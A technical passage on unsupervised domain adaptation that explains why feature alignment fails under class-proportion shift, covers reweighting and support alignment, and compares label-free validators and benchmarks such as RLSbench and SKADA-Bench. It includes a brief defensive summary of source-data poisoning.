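J_Y is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class proportions of the two domains, and J_Z is the divergence between their features. Both are measured in bits, so they range from 0 to 1, and the theorem applies when J_Y is at least J_Z. For shares of 50% and 90%, J_Y is 0.147. With fully matched features, J_Z is 0, and the errors must add up to at least 7.3%. This is a much weaker bound than 40%, but the theorem also covers partly matched features, regardless of what the head predicts. It also holds for separate source and target encoders, so it applies to ADDA. The theorem doesn't reveal every failure. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the class proportions in the counterexample above are equal, so the lower bound is 0 even though the errors add up to 100%.

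*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) extends the theorem to any number of classes and to CDAN, so the limit holds even when the discriminator receives the predicted class.

Wu and colleagues tested a case with the same proportions as the example. Their artificial data had one bell-shaped cluster per class in each domain, with equally sized classes in the source and a 10/90 split in the target. The source-only model reached 89.4% accuracy, while DANN reached 59.1%, just under the 60% maximum for a perfect source classifier under full matching. When the target classes were also equal in size, DANN exceeded 99%.

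### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

If alignment forces errors, longer training should eventually reduce target accuracy. Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by running DANN on four tasks using the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the digits occur in different proportions. They shrank all images to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels so that one small network could process them.

In all four tasks, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then declined gradually. Accuracy on the source training data kept rising throughout, so it didn't reveal the decline. The theory predicts this pattern, but these runs don't prove that class proportions caused it. The three collections also differ in appearance, and adversarial training can deteriorate for other reasons.

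Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide better evidence. They kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the digits, which made the class proportions more unequal. DANN's target accuracy again fell after a few passes through the data, as the encoder merged digits that were more common in the target than in the source with digits that were less common. A version of DANN that accounted for the class proportions kept improving on the same data.

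### Reweighting the classes

That version rests on an assumption called generalised label shift. Ordinary label shift can't hold between photographs and drawings, because the inputs within each class look different. Generalised label shift requires only the features within each class to have the same distribution:

p_S(z | y) = p_T(z | y) for every class y

The class proportions can differ freely between source and target. If the assumption holds, the source and target errors of any head add up to at most twice its error rate on the source class it handles worst. In the two-class example, the assumption holds once the scanner's shift is removed. The head's error rate is 2.3% on each source class, so the sum of its source and target errors is at most 4.6%, and here it equals that bound.

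Under this assumption, the target features should match a reweighted version of the source features, in which each example of class y counts

w_y = p_T(y) / p_S(y)

times. In the two-class example, the weights are 0.2 for class A and 1.8 for class B. The weighted source mean is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. The target mean is 1.8, so matching the means now subtracts exactly 1.

The target proportions are unknown, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them from the model's predictions and its confusion matrix, much as Lipton and colleagues do under ordinary label shift. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

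1. Train for one pass through the data, multiplying each source example's part of the domain loss by its class weight.
2. Estimate new weights from the predictions, restricting them to values that are not negative and imply proportions that add up to 1.
3. Average the new weights with the old ones.

They also weight the classification loss so that every source class counts equally.

A simpler version of this loop works well in the two-class example. The unadapted head assigns 95% of target examples to class B, and correcting for its error rates on the source data gives an estimated class B share of 97.1%. Matching means with the corresponding weights subtracts 0.86, which raises accuracy to 98.6%. Over the next two rounds, the estimated share falls to 91.3% and then 90.3%, and the amount subtracted approaches 1.

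The loop can also fail. Suppose the scanner subtracts 2 instead of adding 1, so that class B lies where class A was in the source. The head assigns almost everything to A, and the first estimate of B's share is zero. Repeating the steps raises this estimate to only about 5.5%, where it stays, and accuracy ends at about 18%. If the encoder has swapped the two classes completely, the loop settles on an estimated share of 10% for B, and the weighted features match perfectly even though 97.7% of the labels are wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues likewise warn that their estimates need not converge to the true weights.

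The method helped most when the proportions differed a lot. The table shows target accuracy on the datasets with 30% of the source examples for half of the classes.

| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | DANN, estimated weights | DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA-2017 | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

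Estimated weights achieved most of the gain from true weights. On the original datasets, whose classes are more balanced, estimated weights improved DANN by only 1.2 to 2.7 points. Nearly all the benefit on digits came from weighting the domain loss. With true weights, weighting the domain loss alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting the classification loss alone raised it to 84.5%. The gains for CDAN were smaller.

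Every figure in the table is the best target accuracy reached during training. A developer without target labels couldn't identify that point and stop there. Because DANN gets worse after its peak, the comparison probably understates the advantage of the weights in real use.

*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) describes another method for the same problem, MARS (Match And Reweight Strategy), which estimates the proportions of groups in the target data and then assigns the groups to source classes by optimal matching. MARS relies less on the head's predictions, but it can still match a group with the wrong class.

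### Relaxed and support-only alignment

Another approach is to demand less of the alignment, so that the method needs no estimate of the proportions. Wu and colleagues require only that target features never be much more common than source features at the same place:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

Full matching is the case β = 0. In the two-class example, subtracting 1 from the target features aligns the classes correctly, but class B is still 1.8 times as common as in the source and class A 0.2 times as common. An encoder can therefore learn this alignment without penalty if β is at least 0.8. On the artificial data where DANN reached 59.1% accuracy, several relaxed versions reached 99.9%. The results of others varied widely from run to run, and one averaged 66.4% with a β of 2, well above the value it needed.

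A looser requirement also permits more wrong answers. In the two-class example, β = 1 would let the encoder place every target example among the source As, because target examples would be only twice as common there as source examples. Accuracy would then be 10%. Wu and colleagues can rule out such solutions only by assuming that each cluster of target inputs has a single label and overlaps with the source, and that the encoder is continuous, so it can't split a cluster between two separated classes. For example, if the source contains small and medium cats and dogs and the target contains medium and large ones, the medium animals could provide the overlap. Their artificial data met these assumptions, which helps explain the near-perfect results.

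Letting β grow without limit leaves only the requirement that source and target features occupy the same region, known as the support of the distribution. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, measure the mismatch as

(average distance from a source feature to the target support) + (average distance from a target feature to the source support)

Whether source and target features match doesn't depend on how many examples lie at each point in feature space, so a target in which 1% of examples are dogs can match a source in which half are.

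Distances to a support are hard to compute with many features, so the method uses a discriminator's output, which is a single number per example. Tong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the supports of these outputs match only if the supports of the features do. This need not be true of a Wasserstein critic. The method compares each output with its nearest neighbour from the other domain. A small batch may contain no examples of a rare class from one domain, in which case examples of that class from the other domain would move towards the wrong class. The method therefore also searches 1,000 stored outputs from earlier batches.

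They tested it with source classes of equal size and target classes of increasingly unequal size. In the most unequal setting for the ten digits, the most common digit was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Method | USPS to MNIST, equal | USPS to MNIST, most unequal | VisDA-2017, equal | VisDA-2017, most unequal |
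|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 71.9% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 45.3% |
| DANN | 97.8% | 57.8% | 75.4% | 43.1% |
| DANN, estimated weights | 97.5% | 74.4% | 73.2% | 45.1% |
| Relaxed alignment, β = 4 | 87.4% | 81.5% | 72.4% | 50.7% |
| Support alignment | 94.1% | 90.4% | 64.8% | 52.5% |

Support alignment was the most accurate method in both settings with unequal class proportions. But when the proportions were equal, its accuracy on VisDA-2017 was more than ten points below DANN's, so a developer who expects similar proportions would lose a lot of accuracy by using it.

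The averages also hide poor accuracy on single classes. On the digit data with the most unequal classes, DANN's accuracy on its worst digit was only 0.9%, compared with 68.4% for support alignment and 16.6% for the source-only model. A classifier that did this badly on a rare disease might still have acceptable overall accuracy.

The support of a whole domain includes all of its classes, so a target dog whose features fall among those of the source cats adds nothing to the mismatch. *CASUAL* (Nguyen, Tran et al., 2023) therefore compares the supports one class at a time. It proves a bound on target error that uses this class-by-class mismatch instead of the usual divergence. Computing the mismatch would require target labels, so the method uses the model's predictions instead and compares the joint support of features and predicted classes, which avoids having to estimate class proportions.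 It also trains the model to make confident predictions that don't change under small changes to the input. Like the other class-aware methods, it still doesn't correct a target dog that the model confidently classifies as a cat.

### Classes present in only one domain

Class proportions differ most when a class is missing. If the source has ten equally common digits and the target has only five of them, full matching forces the head to assign half of the target examples to digits that don't occur there. If the head is perfect on the source, target accuracy is then at most 50%.

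Wu and colleagues ran this test on handwritten digits. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among six versions of relaxed alignment.

| Task | Digits in the target | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6–81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 48.7–67.5% |
| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3–82.0% |
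| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 68.2–86.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 34.7–45.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4% | 81.9% | 58.5–78.8% |

DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four cases with missing digits. In one of them it still reached 57.6%, so its features can't have matched fully, because a full match would have limited it to 50%. Relaxed alignment usually helped, but its six versions differed by up to 19 points on the same data with missing digits, and the best version varied by task.

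*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* reports an even simpler test, in which the source and target were both MNIST and differed only in which digits the target included. Training on the source labels alone should be close to ideal, since the images come from the same collection. DANN did steadily worse as more digits were removed from the target. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing but was no better than the source-only model when many were.

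The paper also trained a new head on DANN's features using target labels. This head was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on target data. The features therefore still contained the information needed to tell the digits apart. DANN failed because it mapped target digits to regions of feature space that the source head assigned to other digits.

A class that occurs only in the target is harder to handle. The head has no output for it, so the classifier gets every example wrong, and full alignment moves those examples in among the known classes. Class weights don't help, because the weight of a class with no source examples is undefined. Support alignment also pulls such examples towards the source. Tong and colleagues suggest keeping only one of support alignment's two distances when the target lacks some source classes. The distance from target to source would suit that case,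 because it lets source classes go unmatched. For new target classes, a developer would need the distance from source to target, and a way to recognise examples that belong to no known class.

### Testing the corrections together

Most of these methods did well in the papers that introduced them, but those papers used different datasets and different ways of choosing settings. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on equal terms, using 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour slides, satellite photographs and hospital readmissions. The comparison covered 560 source-target pairs, made by changing the target's class proportions while keeping its natural differences from the source, and involved training more than 30,000 models. It used source accuracy to decide when to stop training, without looking at target labels.

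When class proportions were similar in the source and target data, the adaptation methods often beat the source-only model. When the proportions differed most, almost all of the methods did worse than that model on images. These included methods that train on pseudo-labels or recompute normalisation statistics, so the problem isn't confined to adversarial training.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

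1. Before each pass through the data, sample the source so that its classes are equally common, and sample the target so that the model's predicted classes are equally common.
2. After training, estimate the true target proportions and adjust the predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule.

In the two-class example with 90% Bs, the first correction gives an accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 69% for ordinary mean matching. The unadapted head assigns 5% of target examples to class A, and nearly all of these are As. Sampling the two predicted classes equally lowers the target mean from 1.8 to 0.76, and this lower mean is the one subtracted. The correction works because the unadapted head already finds half of the As, and if it found none, there would be no predicted As to sample.

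Across the benchmark, the corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the proportions were very different and changed it by less than half a point when they weren't. Resampling rarely lowered accuracy. Adjusting the probabilities lowered the accuracy of a few methods slightly when the proportions had hardly changed, probably because the estimates contain some error even then.

The class-weighted versions of DANN and CDAN did worse than their original results suggested. They improved on DANN and CDAN, but with very unequal class proportions they were often less accurate than the source-only model. Tong and colleagues' results on VisDA-2017 show the same. These findings are compatible with the original results, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues mainly compared their method with the unweighted versions and reported results from the best point in training. Garg and colleagues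 also used stronger source-only models, with better data augmentation and settings, which left less room for improvement.

No method was best on every type of data. With both corrections, FixMatch did best on images and CDAN on tables. On text, the source-only model with adjusted probabilities did best, and it involves no alignment. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, one of the methods that needs the least computation, often beat all the others on images when the proportions were most unequal, provided it had both corrections.

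These tests change the class proportions artificially, by sampling from existing datasets. In a hospital, when a disease becomes more or less common, treatment or the age of patients may change too, which also alters how each class looks. Garg and colleagues give the COVID-19 epidemic as an example. The estimates of the proportions assume that the classes look the same in both domains, and nobody has a general account of how much less accurate the estimates become when this is only roughly true.

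### Lost information and domains that do not overlap

Alignment can fail even if the class proportions are equal and known. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* constructs a case with two input features, each between −1 and 1. An example belongs to class 1 if its second feature is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

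If the encoder can keep only one of the two features, either choice gives values spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both domains, so the alignment is perfect. Either choice also allows perfect accuracy on the source, since a negative first feature implies a positive second one there. But on the target, keeping the second feature gives 100% accuracy and keeping the first gives 0%. Covariate shift holds for the original inputs, and an aligned encoder that allows perfect accuracy in both domains exists, but it can't be identified from the training data.

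The first feature is a shortcut. Alignment doesn't remove it because it has the same distribution in both domains, and only its relation to the label has reversed.

The paper also derives a bound that separates what developers can measure from what they can't. It has three parts:

- the source error, with greater weight on features that are more common in the target
- a penalty for target features that fall where the source has few or none
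- the extra target error that results from information the encoder has discarded

Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the first two parts, but not the third. The third part is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the features. The paper therefore suggests training the encoder to allow an approximate reconstruction of each input. But an invertible encoder can't make two separate domains overlap, so the second part stays large. To make them overlap, the encoder has to discard some information, and checking that it discarded the right information would require target labels.

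The second part also differs from the usual distances in what it penalizes. The paper compares two pairs of domains. In the first, the source covers the whole target but in different proportions, and in the second, part of the target lies outside the source. The source labels are enough to learn the target only in the first pair, yet MMD is smaller for the second, so a smaller MMD can accompany a more dangerous mismatch. The new penalty is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

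### Poisoned source data

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) showed that adding harmful examples to the labelled source data can make adaptation methods align target classes with the wrong source classes, without any change to the target data. This happens because alignment moves target features towards whichever source features they match most easily, and there are no target labels to check the result against.

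Class weights and relaxed alignment do not protect against deliberately mislabelled source data, because they only address class proportions. A small distance between the domains does not rule out an attack either, since a successful one can leave the features well aligned. More direct precautions are to control who can contribute source data and to have an expert label a small random sample from the target domain. If 50 of 100 sampled predictions are wrong, the classifier is failing on the target domain, whether or not an attacker caused it.

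## Choosing methods and settings without target labels

Every alignment method has settings to choose, such as the loss weight λ, the learning rate and when to stop training. In ordinary supervised learning, developers train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled examples. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the target examples have no labels, so developers need a validator, a score that they can compute without them and use to choose among adapted models. In careful tests, models chosen this way have usually been several percentage points less accurate than the best ones available, and sometimes less accurate than the source-only model.

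### How tuning on target labels inflated results

Researchers have target labels for their benchmark datasets, and for years most used these labels to choose settings. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Official code was available for 35 of them, and in 30 cases it selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers reported using one of three label-free validators, but the code for five of these used target labels and the code for the sixth used prediction entropy.

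New methods also looked better because researchers rarely reran the older ones and copied accuracies from earlier papers instead. Musgrave and colleagues reran methods from 20 papers on 19 source-target pairs, trying 100 random settings for each method and pair. They tuned every method with target labels, so that all had the same advantage. The table gives the best method's largest lead on any single pair, in percentage points. The reported figures are averages over papers from 2021.

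| Lead of the best method over | Office-31, reported | Office-31, rerun | Office-Home, reported | Office-Home, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 26.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |

More than half of the reported progress since DANN disappeared once DANN was tuned as carefully as its successors. The rerun may be somewhat unfair to the newer methods, since they all had to use the same optimiser and batch size.

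### Validators based on source labels

The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source examples. It works if the models that do best on the source also do best on the target. This is often true of models trained without adaptation, but alignment can lower source accuracy somewhat while raising target accuracy, and then the source-only model scores highest.

In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) compared validators on a million saved models from ten methods with 100 settings each. Source accuracy was the best validator on average for six of the methods, but on DomainNet-126, selecting by it almost always returned the unadapted model for those six. If target labels had guided the choice, DANN would have gained between 1.4 and 11.2 points on each of the dataset's 12 source-target pairs.

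Importance-weighted validation multiplies the loss on each held-out source example by its importance weight w. Like importance-weighted training, it assumes covariate shift and a source that contains every kind of target input. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that images from two domains rarely overlap this much, which makes some weights very large. Its method, deep embedded validation (DEV), instead computes the weights from the adapted features, where the domains should be closer together.

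DEV also corrects for chance variation in the weights, which should average 1. If ℓ is the loss on an example, the score is

mean(wℓ) + η × (mean(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

Suppose the weighted loss averages 0.30 but the weights average 1.2 instead of the expected 1. The sample contains too many heavily weighted examples, so 0.30 is probably too high. With η = −0.25, the corrected score is 0.25. If the correlation between wℓ and w is 0.8, the correction removes 64% of the variance. But the formula for η has the variance of the weights in its denominator, so the score can become extremely large when the weights are nearly equal. Musgrave and colleagues' variant, DEV-N, rescales the weights to prevent this.

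Both weighted validators assume that a given input or feature has the same label probabilities in both domains. In the two-class example, the new scanner breaks this assumption for the features. Even with exact weights and unlimited data, the unadapted model's estimated accuracy is 93.6%, while its true accuracy is 75%. For the mirror-image alignment, which replaces z with 1 − z and swaps the classes, all the weights equal 1 and the estimate is 97.7%, although the true accuracy is 2.3%.

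### Confidence and neighbourhoods

Prediction entropy needs no source data. It scores a model by how uncertain its target predictions are on average, on the assumption that confident models tend to be right. A small case shows the weakness. Take ten target images, five of tumours and five of normal tissue, and three candidate models:

- Model 1 gives the correct class a probability of 90% on nine images, and calls one normal image a tumour with a probability of 60%.
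- Model 2 calls every image a tumour with a probability of 99%.
- Model 3 gives the wrong class a probability of 99% on every image.

| Model | Accuracy | Average entropy (lower is better) | Information maximisation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.06 | 0.64 |

A developer who selects by entropy would reject the only useful model. The last column shows information maximisation, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it tends to be higher for models that use all the classes. It correctly ranks Model 1 above Model 2, but it is highest for Model 3, which is wrong about every image. A score that depends only on how confident and varied the predictions are cannot detect a consistent swap of two classes.

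Soft neighbourhood density (SND) measures whether target examples form tight groups. For each target example, it converts the similarities to all the other examples into a probability distribution and computes the entropy, then averages these entropies. A high score means that each example has many close neighbours. If 100 examples form two tight, well-separated groups of 50, each has 49 close neighbours and the score is about ln 49 = 3.9. But if the encoder collapses and maps all 100 examples to the same point, each has 99 close neighbours and the score rises to ln 99 = 4.6, the highest possible. Using SND therefore means assuming that the model has not collapsed.

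### Circular and mixed-sample validation

Circular validation, also called reverse validation, adapts a model from source to target and uses it to label the target examples. It then treats those pseudo-labels as true, adapts a second model back to the source, and measures that model's accuracy against the real source labels. Mistakes in the first adaptation should cause mistakes in the second, but the two can also cancel out. If the first model swaps the classes in a binary task and the second swaps them back, every source example gets the right label. Circular validation also doubles the training time, and developers normally use it to compare whole training runs, so they still need another validator to decide when to stop training.

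Mixed-sample validation (MixVal) blends pairs of target examples and labels each blend using the model's own predictions for the pair. The score is the share of blends for which the model predicts that label. Blends within one predicted class test whether the class forms a dense group, and blends of two classes test where the boundary lies. The method assumes that boundaries between true classes run through sparse regions. Like entropy, it gives the same score to a model and to a copy with two class names swapped.

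### Accuracy lost in selection

In their 2021 study, Musgrave and colleagues also used validators to choose among all the trained models on 11 source-target pairs. On Office-31's Amazon-to-webcam task, the best models had 94–95% accuracy. Selecting by information maximisation gave 77.8%, while selecting by DEV or SND gave 3.2%, which is chance for 31 classes. Discarding models that had lost more than 2% of the source-only model's source accuracy raised DEV's result to 79.1%, but selecting by SND still gave chance accuracy, as it did on all 11 pairs.

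Selection was safer when the researchers fixed the method first and used the validator only to choose its settings. With the same filter on source accuracy, choosing settings by DEV lost 3.3 points on average for MCC and 5.5 for DANN. But the loss varied widely between pairs, so a developer can't correct for it in advance by subtracting the average.

The best combination in the 2022 study by Musgrave and colleagues was MCC with a new validator called ClassAMI, which clusters the features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. Across Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet-126, this combination reached 68.6% accuracy, only 2.3 points below selection with target labels. But on the digits task from MNIST to MNIST-M, it reached 49.9%, below the source-only model's 57.6%.

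A validator can rank most models correctly and still choose a poor one, because only the top of the ranking affects the choice. On one Office-Home task, the rank correlation between entropy and target accuracy was 0.845, but models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy. When Musgrave and colleagues gave more weight to models with high scores or high accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.247.

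### SKADA-Bench

Most of this evidence comes from photographs. Lalou and colleagues designed SKADA-Bench to cover other kinds of data and to choose every setting without target labels. They tested 20 "shallow" methods, which work on fixed features instead of training an encoder: seven that reweight the source, six that map one domain onto the other, four that look for a shared subspace, and three others. The eight real datasets include three of images, two of text, two of tabular data and one of electrical brain signals (EEG), and provide 51 source-target pairs. Four simulated datasets each contain one known type of shift.

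The benchmark uses nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside 20% of the source and target data for the final test.
2. Split the rest again into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Train the method with each candidate setting, and compute every validator without target labels.
3. Repeat step 2 on five random splits, and choose the setting with the best average score.
4. Retrain with that setting on all the data not set aside, and use target labels only to measure accuracy on the final test data.

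The whole procedure runs five times with different test data. The next table shows the Pearson correlation between each validator's scores and target accuracy over all methods and datasets.

| Validator | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy, DEV and SND | 0.06 or less |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| Importance-weighted source accuracy | 0.56 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on target validation labels | 0.98 |

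Even the two best label-free validators were imprecise. When either gave a score close to 1, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The correlations also pool easy and hard datasets, so they may overstate how well a validator distinguishes between settings on a single dataset.

The accuracy results below cover nine of the 20 methods. The average rank compares all methods over the real datasets, and lower is better.

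| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | Digits | Newsgroups | Reviews | Mushrooms | Phishing | EEG | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 65% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 70% | 72% | 91% | 55% | 10.7 |
| Linear optimal transport | 66% | 57% | 64% | 82% | 70% | 76% | 91% | 61% | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 65% | 57% | 62% | 73% | 70% | 72% | 92% | 62% | 5.1 |
| Subspace alignment | 65% | 57% | 56% | 88% | 67% | 78% | 89% | 53% | 7.8 |
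| MMD, shift and scale | 65% | 56% | 55% | 97% | 63% | 85% | – | 50% | 8.2 |
| Optimal transport, class penalty | – | 53% | 62% | 97% | 68% | 82% | 89% | 52% | 8.3 |
| Reweighting by discriminator | 63% | 54% | 50% | 60% | 68% | 75% | 91% | 56% | 8.8 |
| Exact optimal transport | 60% | 51% | 61% | 76% | 68% | 63% | 84% | 47% | 10.2 |
| Kernel mean matching | 64% | 54% | 52% | 70% | 57% | 74% | 91% | 52% | 11.7 |
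| Transfer component analysis | 4% | 2% | 7% | 61% | 61% | 49% | 48% | 26% | 17.6 |
| Trained on target labels | 89% | 80% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 97% | 64% | 1.6 |

Linear optimal transport, which treats each domain as a single Gaussian and finds the linear map that shifts one onto the other with the least movement, had the best average rank of the 20 methods, followed by CORAL. To the nearest percentage point, neither lost accuracy on any real dataset. More flexible methods had larger gains on some datasets and larger losses on others. One likely reason is that the linear methods have few settings to tune, and the papers that introduced these two list none. By contrast, kernel mean matching and two versions of optimal transport lost up to 10 points when their settings were chosen with a label-free validator instead of target labels.

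The simulated data show why a safe default is useful when the type of shift is unknown. Under conditional shift, exact optimal transport raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, matching a classifier trained on target labels. Under label shift, it lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%, while most reweighting methods stayed close to the source-only accuracy.

Lalou and colleagues also tested seven deep methods, which train the encoder, on four of the datasets. The results come from a single split into training and test data, so small differences between them mean little.

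| Deep method | Digits | Office-31 | Office-Home | EEG | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 85% | 77% | 58% | 54% | – |
| Deep CORAL | 93% | 77% | 59% | 54% | MixVal |
| DAN | 86% | 75% | 56% | 53% | Importance-weighted |
| DANN | 90% | 79% | 59% | 41% | MixVal |
| DeepJDOT | 90% | 82% | 62% | 54% | Entropy |
| MCC | 93% | 83% | 66% | 53% | MixVal |
| MDD | 87% | 78% | 56% | 40% | MixVal |
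| SPA (aligns similarity graphs) | 91% | 78% | 56% | 41% | DEV |
| Trained on target labels | 98% | 96% | 83% | 56% | – |

MCC gained 6 points on Office-31, compared with 13 in the paper that introduced it. The validator probably explains only part of the difference, because the two tests also divided the data differently. On EEG data, where each domain has few examples, three of the seven deep methods lost at least 13 points, and linear optimal transport on fixed features beat all seven.

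Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because the benchmark uses target labels to choose a validator for each method. It picks the one that gave the method the highest average target accuracy over the real datasets.

### Agreement between models

Hospitals face the harder problem of choosing the method and its settings together. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) studied seven transfers between medical datasets, five for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and two for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each transfer, they used nine of their ten adaptation methods and saved 150 versions of each, so a validator had to select one model from 1,350.

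The best of these models averaged 90.8% balanced accuracy. Models selected with DEV-N, the best single validator, averaged 81.5%, which is 9.3 points lower. Models selected by source accuracy alone averaged 80.7%.

Xiong and colleagues reduced the loss by combining validators:

1. Within each adaptation method, let each of 13 validators nominate its highest-scoring model.
2. Average the predicted probabilities of all the nominated models, and take the most probable class for each target image as a reference label.
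3. Deploy the single model, out of all 1,350, whose predictions agree best with the reference labels, counting each class equally.

This raised average accuracy to 84.5%, which is 6.4 points below the best available model. It beat each individual validator on five of the seven transfers. Accuracy was 81.7% when each validator could nominate only one model from the whole pool, instead of nominating models separately within each method. Averaging all 1,350 models without using the validators gave 83.0%, so averaging many models accounted for much of the benefit.

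The approach relies on different models making different mistakes. If most of them label the same healthy scans as diseased, the reference labels will contain that error, and models that share it will score too well. The remaining 6.4 points may also overstate what better selection could recover, because the top score among 1,350 models on a small test set is partly luck.

### Estimating accuracy before adapting

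Developers may also have several possible source datasets and pretrained encoders, and adapting every combination is expensive. *PAS* proposes a score, the potential adaptability score, for narrowing the choice before any adaptation. It averages the source features of each class to get one centre per class, then measures the distance from each target example to the nearest centre, d₁, and to the second nearest, d₂. Distances depend only on the angle between feature vectors. The score is the average of

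(d₂ − d₁) / d₂

over target examples. An example with distances of 0.2 and 0.5 contributes 0.6, and one halfway between two centres contributes 0.

Across four image benchmarks and several encoders, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy after adaptation, compared with 0.37 for MMD and −0.16 for the proxy A-distance. The A-distance predicted accuracy poorly partly because a classifier could often separate the domains perfectly, which gave every pair the same value of 2. Within single benchmarks, the new score's correlation was lower, ranging from 0.56 to 0.81.

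The score treats the nearest class as the correct one, so it can't detect target examples that lie near the wrong class. On the ImageCLEF benchmark, with ImageNet as the source and ResNet-50 as the encoder, the score was nearly the same for two targets (0.299 and 0.297), but accuracy after adaptation was 95.9% on the first and 77.9% on the second. Many images in the second target contain several objects, and the nearest class often matched an object other than the labelled one. The accuracies came from published results, many of which probably involved tuning on target labels.

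### What a few target labels change

Accuracy can be measured directly with labels for even a small random sample of target examples. In the tests of test-time adaptation by Cygert and colleagues, selecting with 100 labels did at least as well as selecting by entropy in 26 of 30 comparisons, and at least as well as selecting by source accuracy in 18. But 100 labels did not always find the best setting. For EATA on ImageNet-C, the setting selected with 100 labels reached 32.3% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for the best label-free choice and 36.0% for the best setting. Each method also had at most 16 candidate settings, far fewer than the 1,350 models in the medical study.

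How many labels a developer needs depends on how far apart the candidates are in accuracy. A few dozen are enough to spot a collapsed model, but closer candidates need more. If a model has an accuracy of 80%, the standard error with 100 labels is 4 points. Comparing two models on the same examples is more precise than this suggests, because examples on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose only the first model is right on 10% of examples and only the second on 5%. The first is then 5 points more accurate. With 100 labels, the standard error of the measured difference is 3.8 points, so the first model scores higher about 90% of the time. With 400 labels, this rises to more than 99%.

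When developers choose the highest-scoring of many models, its score usually overestimates its true accuracy. If 1,000 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made unrelated errors, the best score on 100 labeled examples would typically be about 92%. Real candidates make similar errors, which reduces this effect, but developers still need separate labels to estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

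You et al. and Musgrave et al. argue that target labels would be more useful for training than for testing. Training on them would turn the problem into semi-supervised adaptation, which often gives higher accuracy. But a hundred labels spread over 65 classes provide only one or two training examples per class, whereas testing on them can show that an adapted model is worse than the one it was meant to replace.

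## How much accuracy alignment recovers in practice

Feature alignment has recovered most of the lost accuracy on some shifts and little on others, and on several realistic benchmarks it has lowered accuracy further. Its gains tend to shrink as encoders improve. Some of the largest improvements have come from other changes, such as randomly altering the training images or pre-training the encoder on unlabelled target data.

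### Reading a gain

The size of a gain is hard to judge without two reference points, the source-only model's accuracy on the target and the accuracy of a model trained on target labels. The share of the gap that a method closes is

(adapted − source-only) / (target-trained − source-only)

An adaptation method that raises accuracy from 60% to 66% closes 20% of the gap if a model trained on the target reaches 90%, but 75% of the gap if that model reaches only 68%, in which case there is little left to gain. The target-trained model's accuracy isn't a strict upper limit, because a model trained on few target labels can do worse than one that also learns from a large source dataset.

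The source-only model also has to match the adapted one in everything but the adaptation. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, took the published code for several methods, switched off the adaptation losses and trained on the source data alone. The accuracies should have been the same, but they differed considerably. For instance, the code for CDAN averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image, and the code for another method used stronger data augmentation. A paper that compares its method with a baseline from someone else's code may credit alignment with gains that came from these differences.

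### Eight realistic shifts

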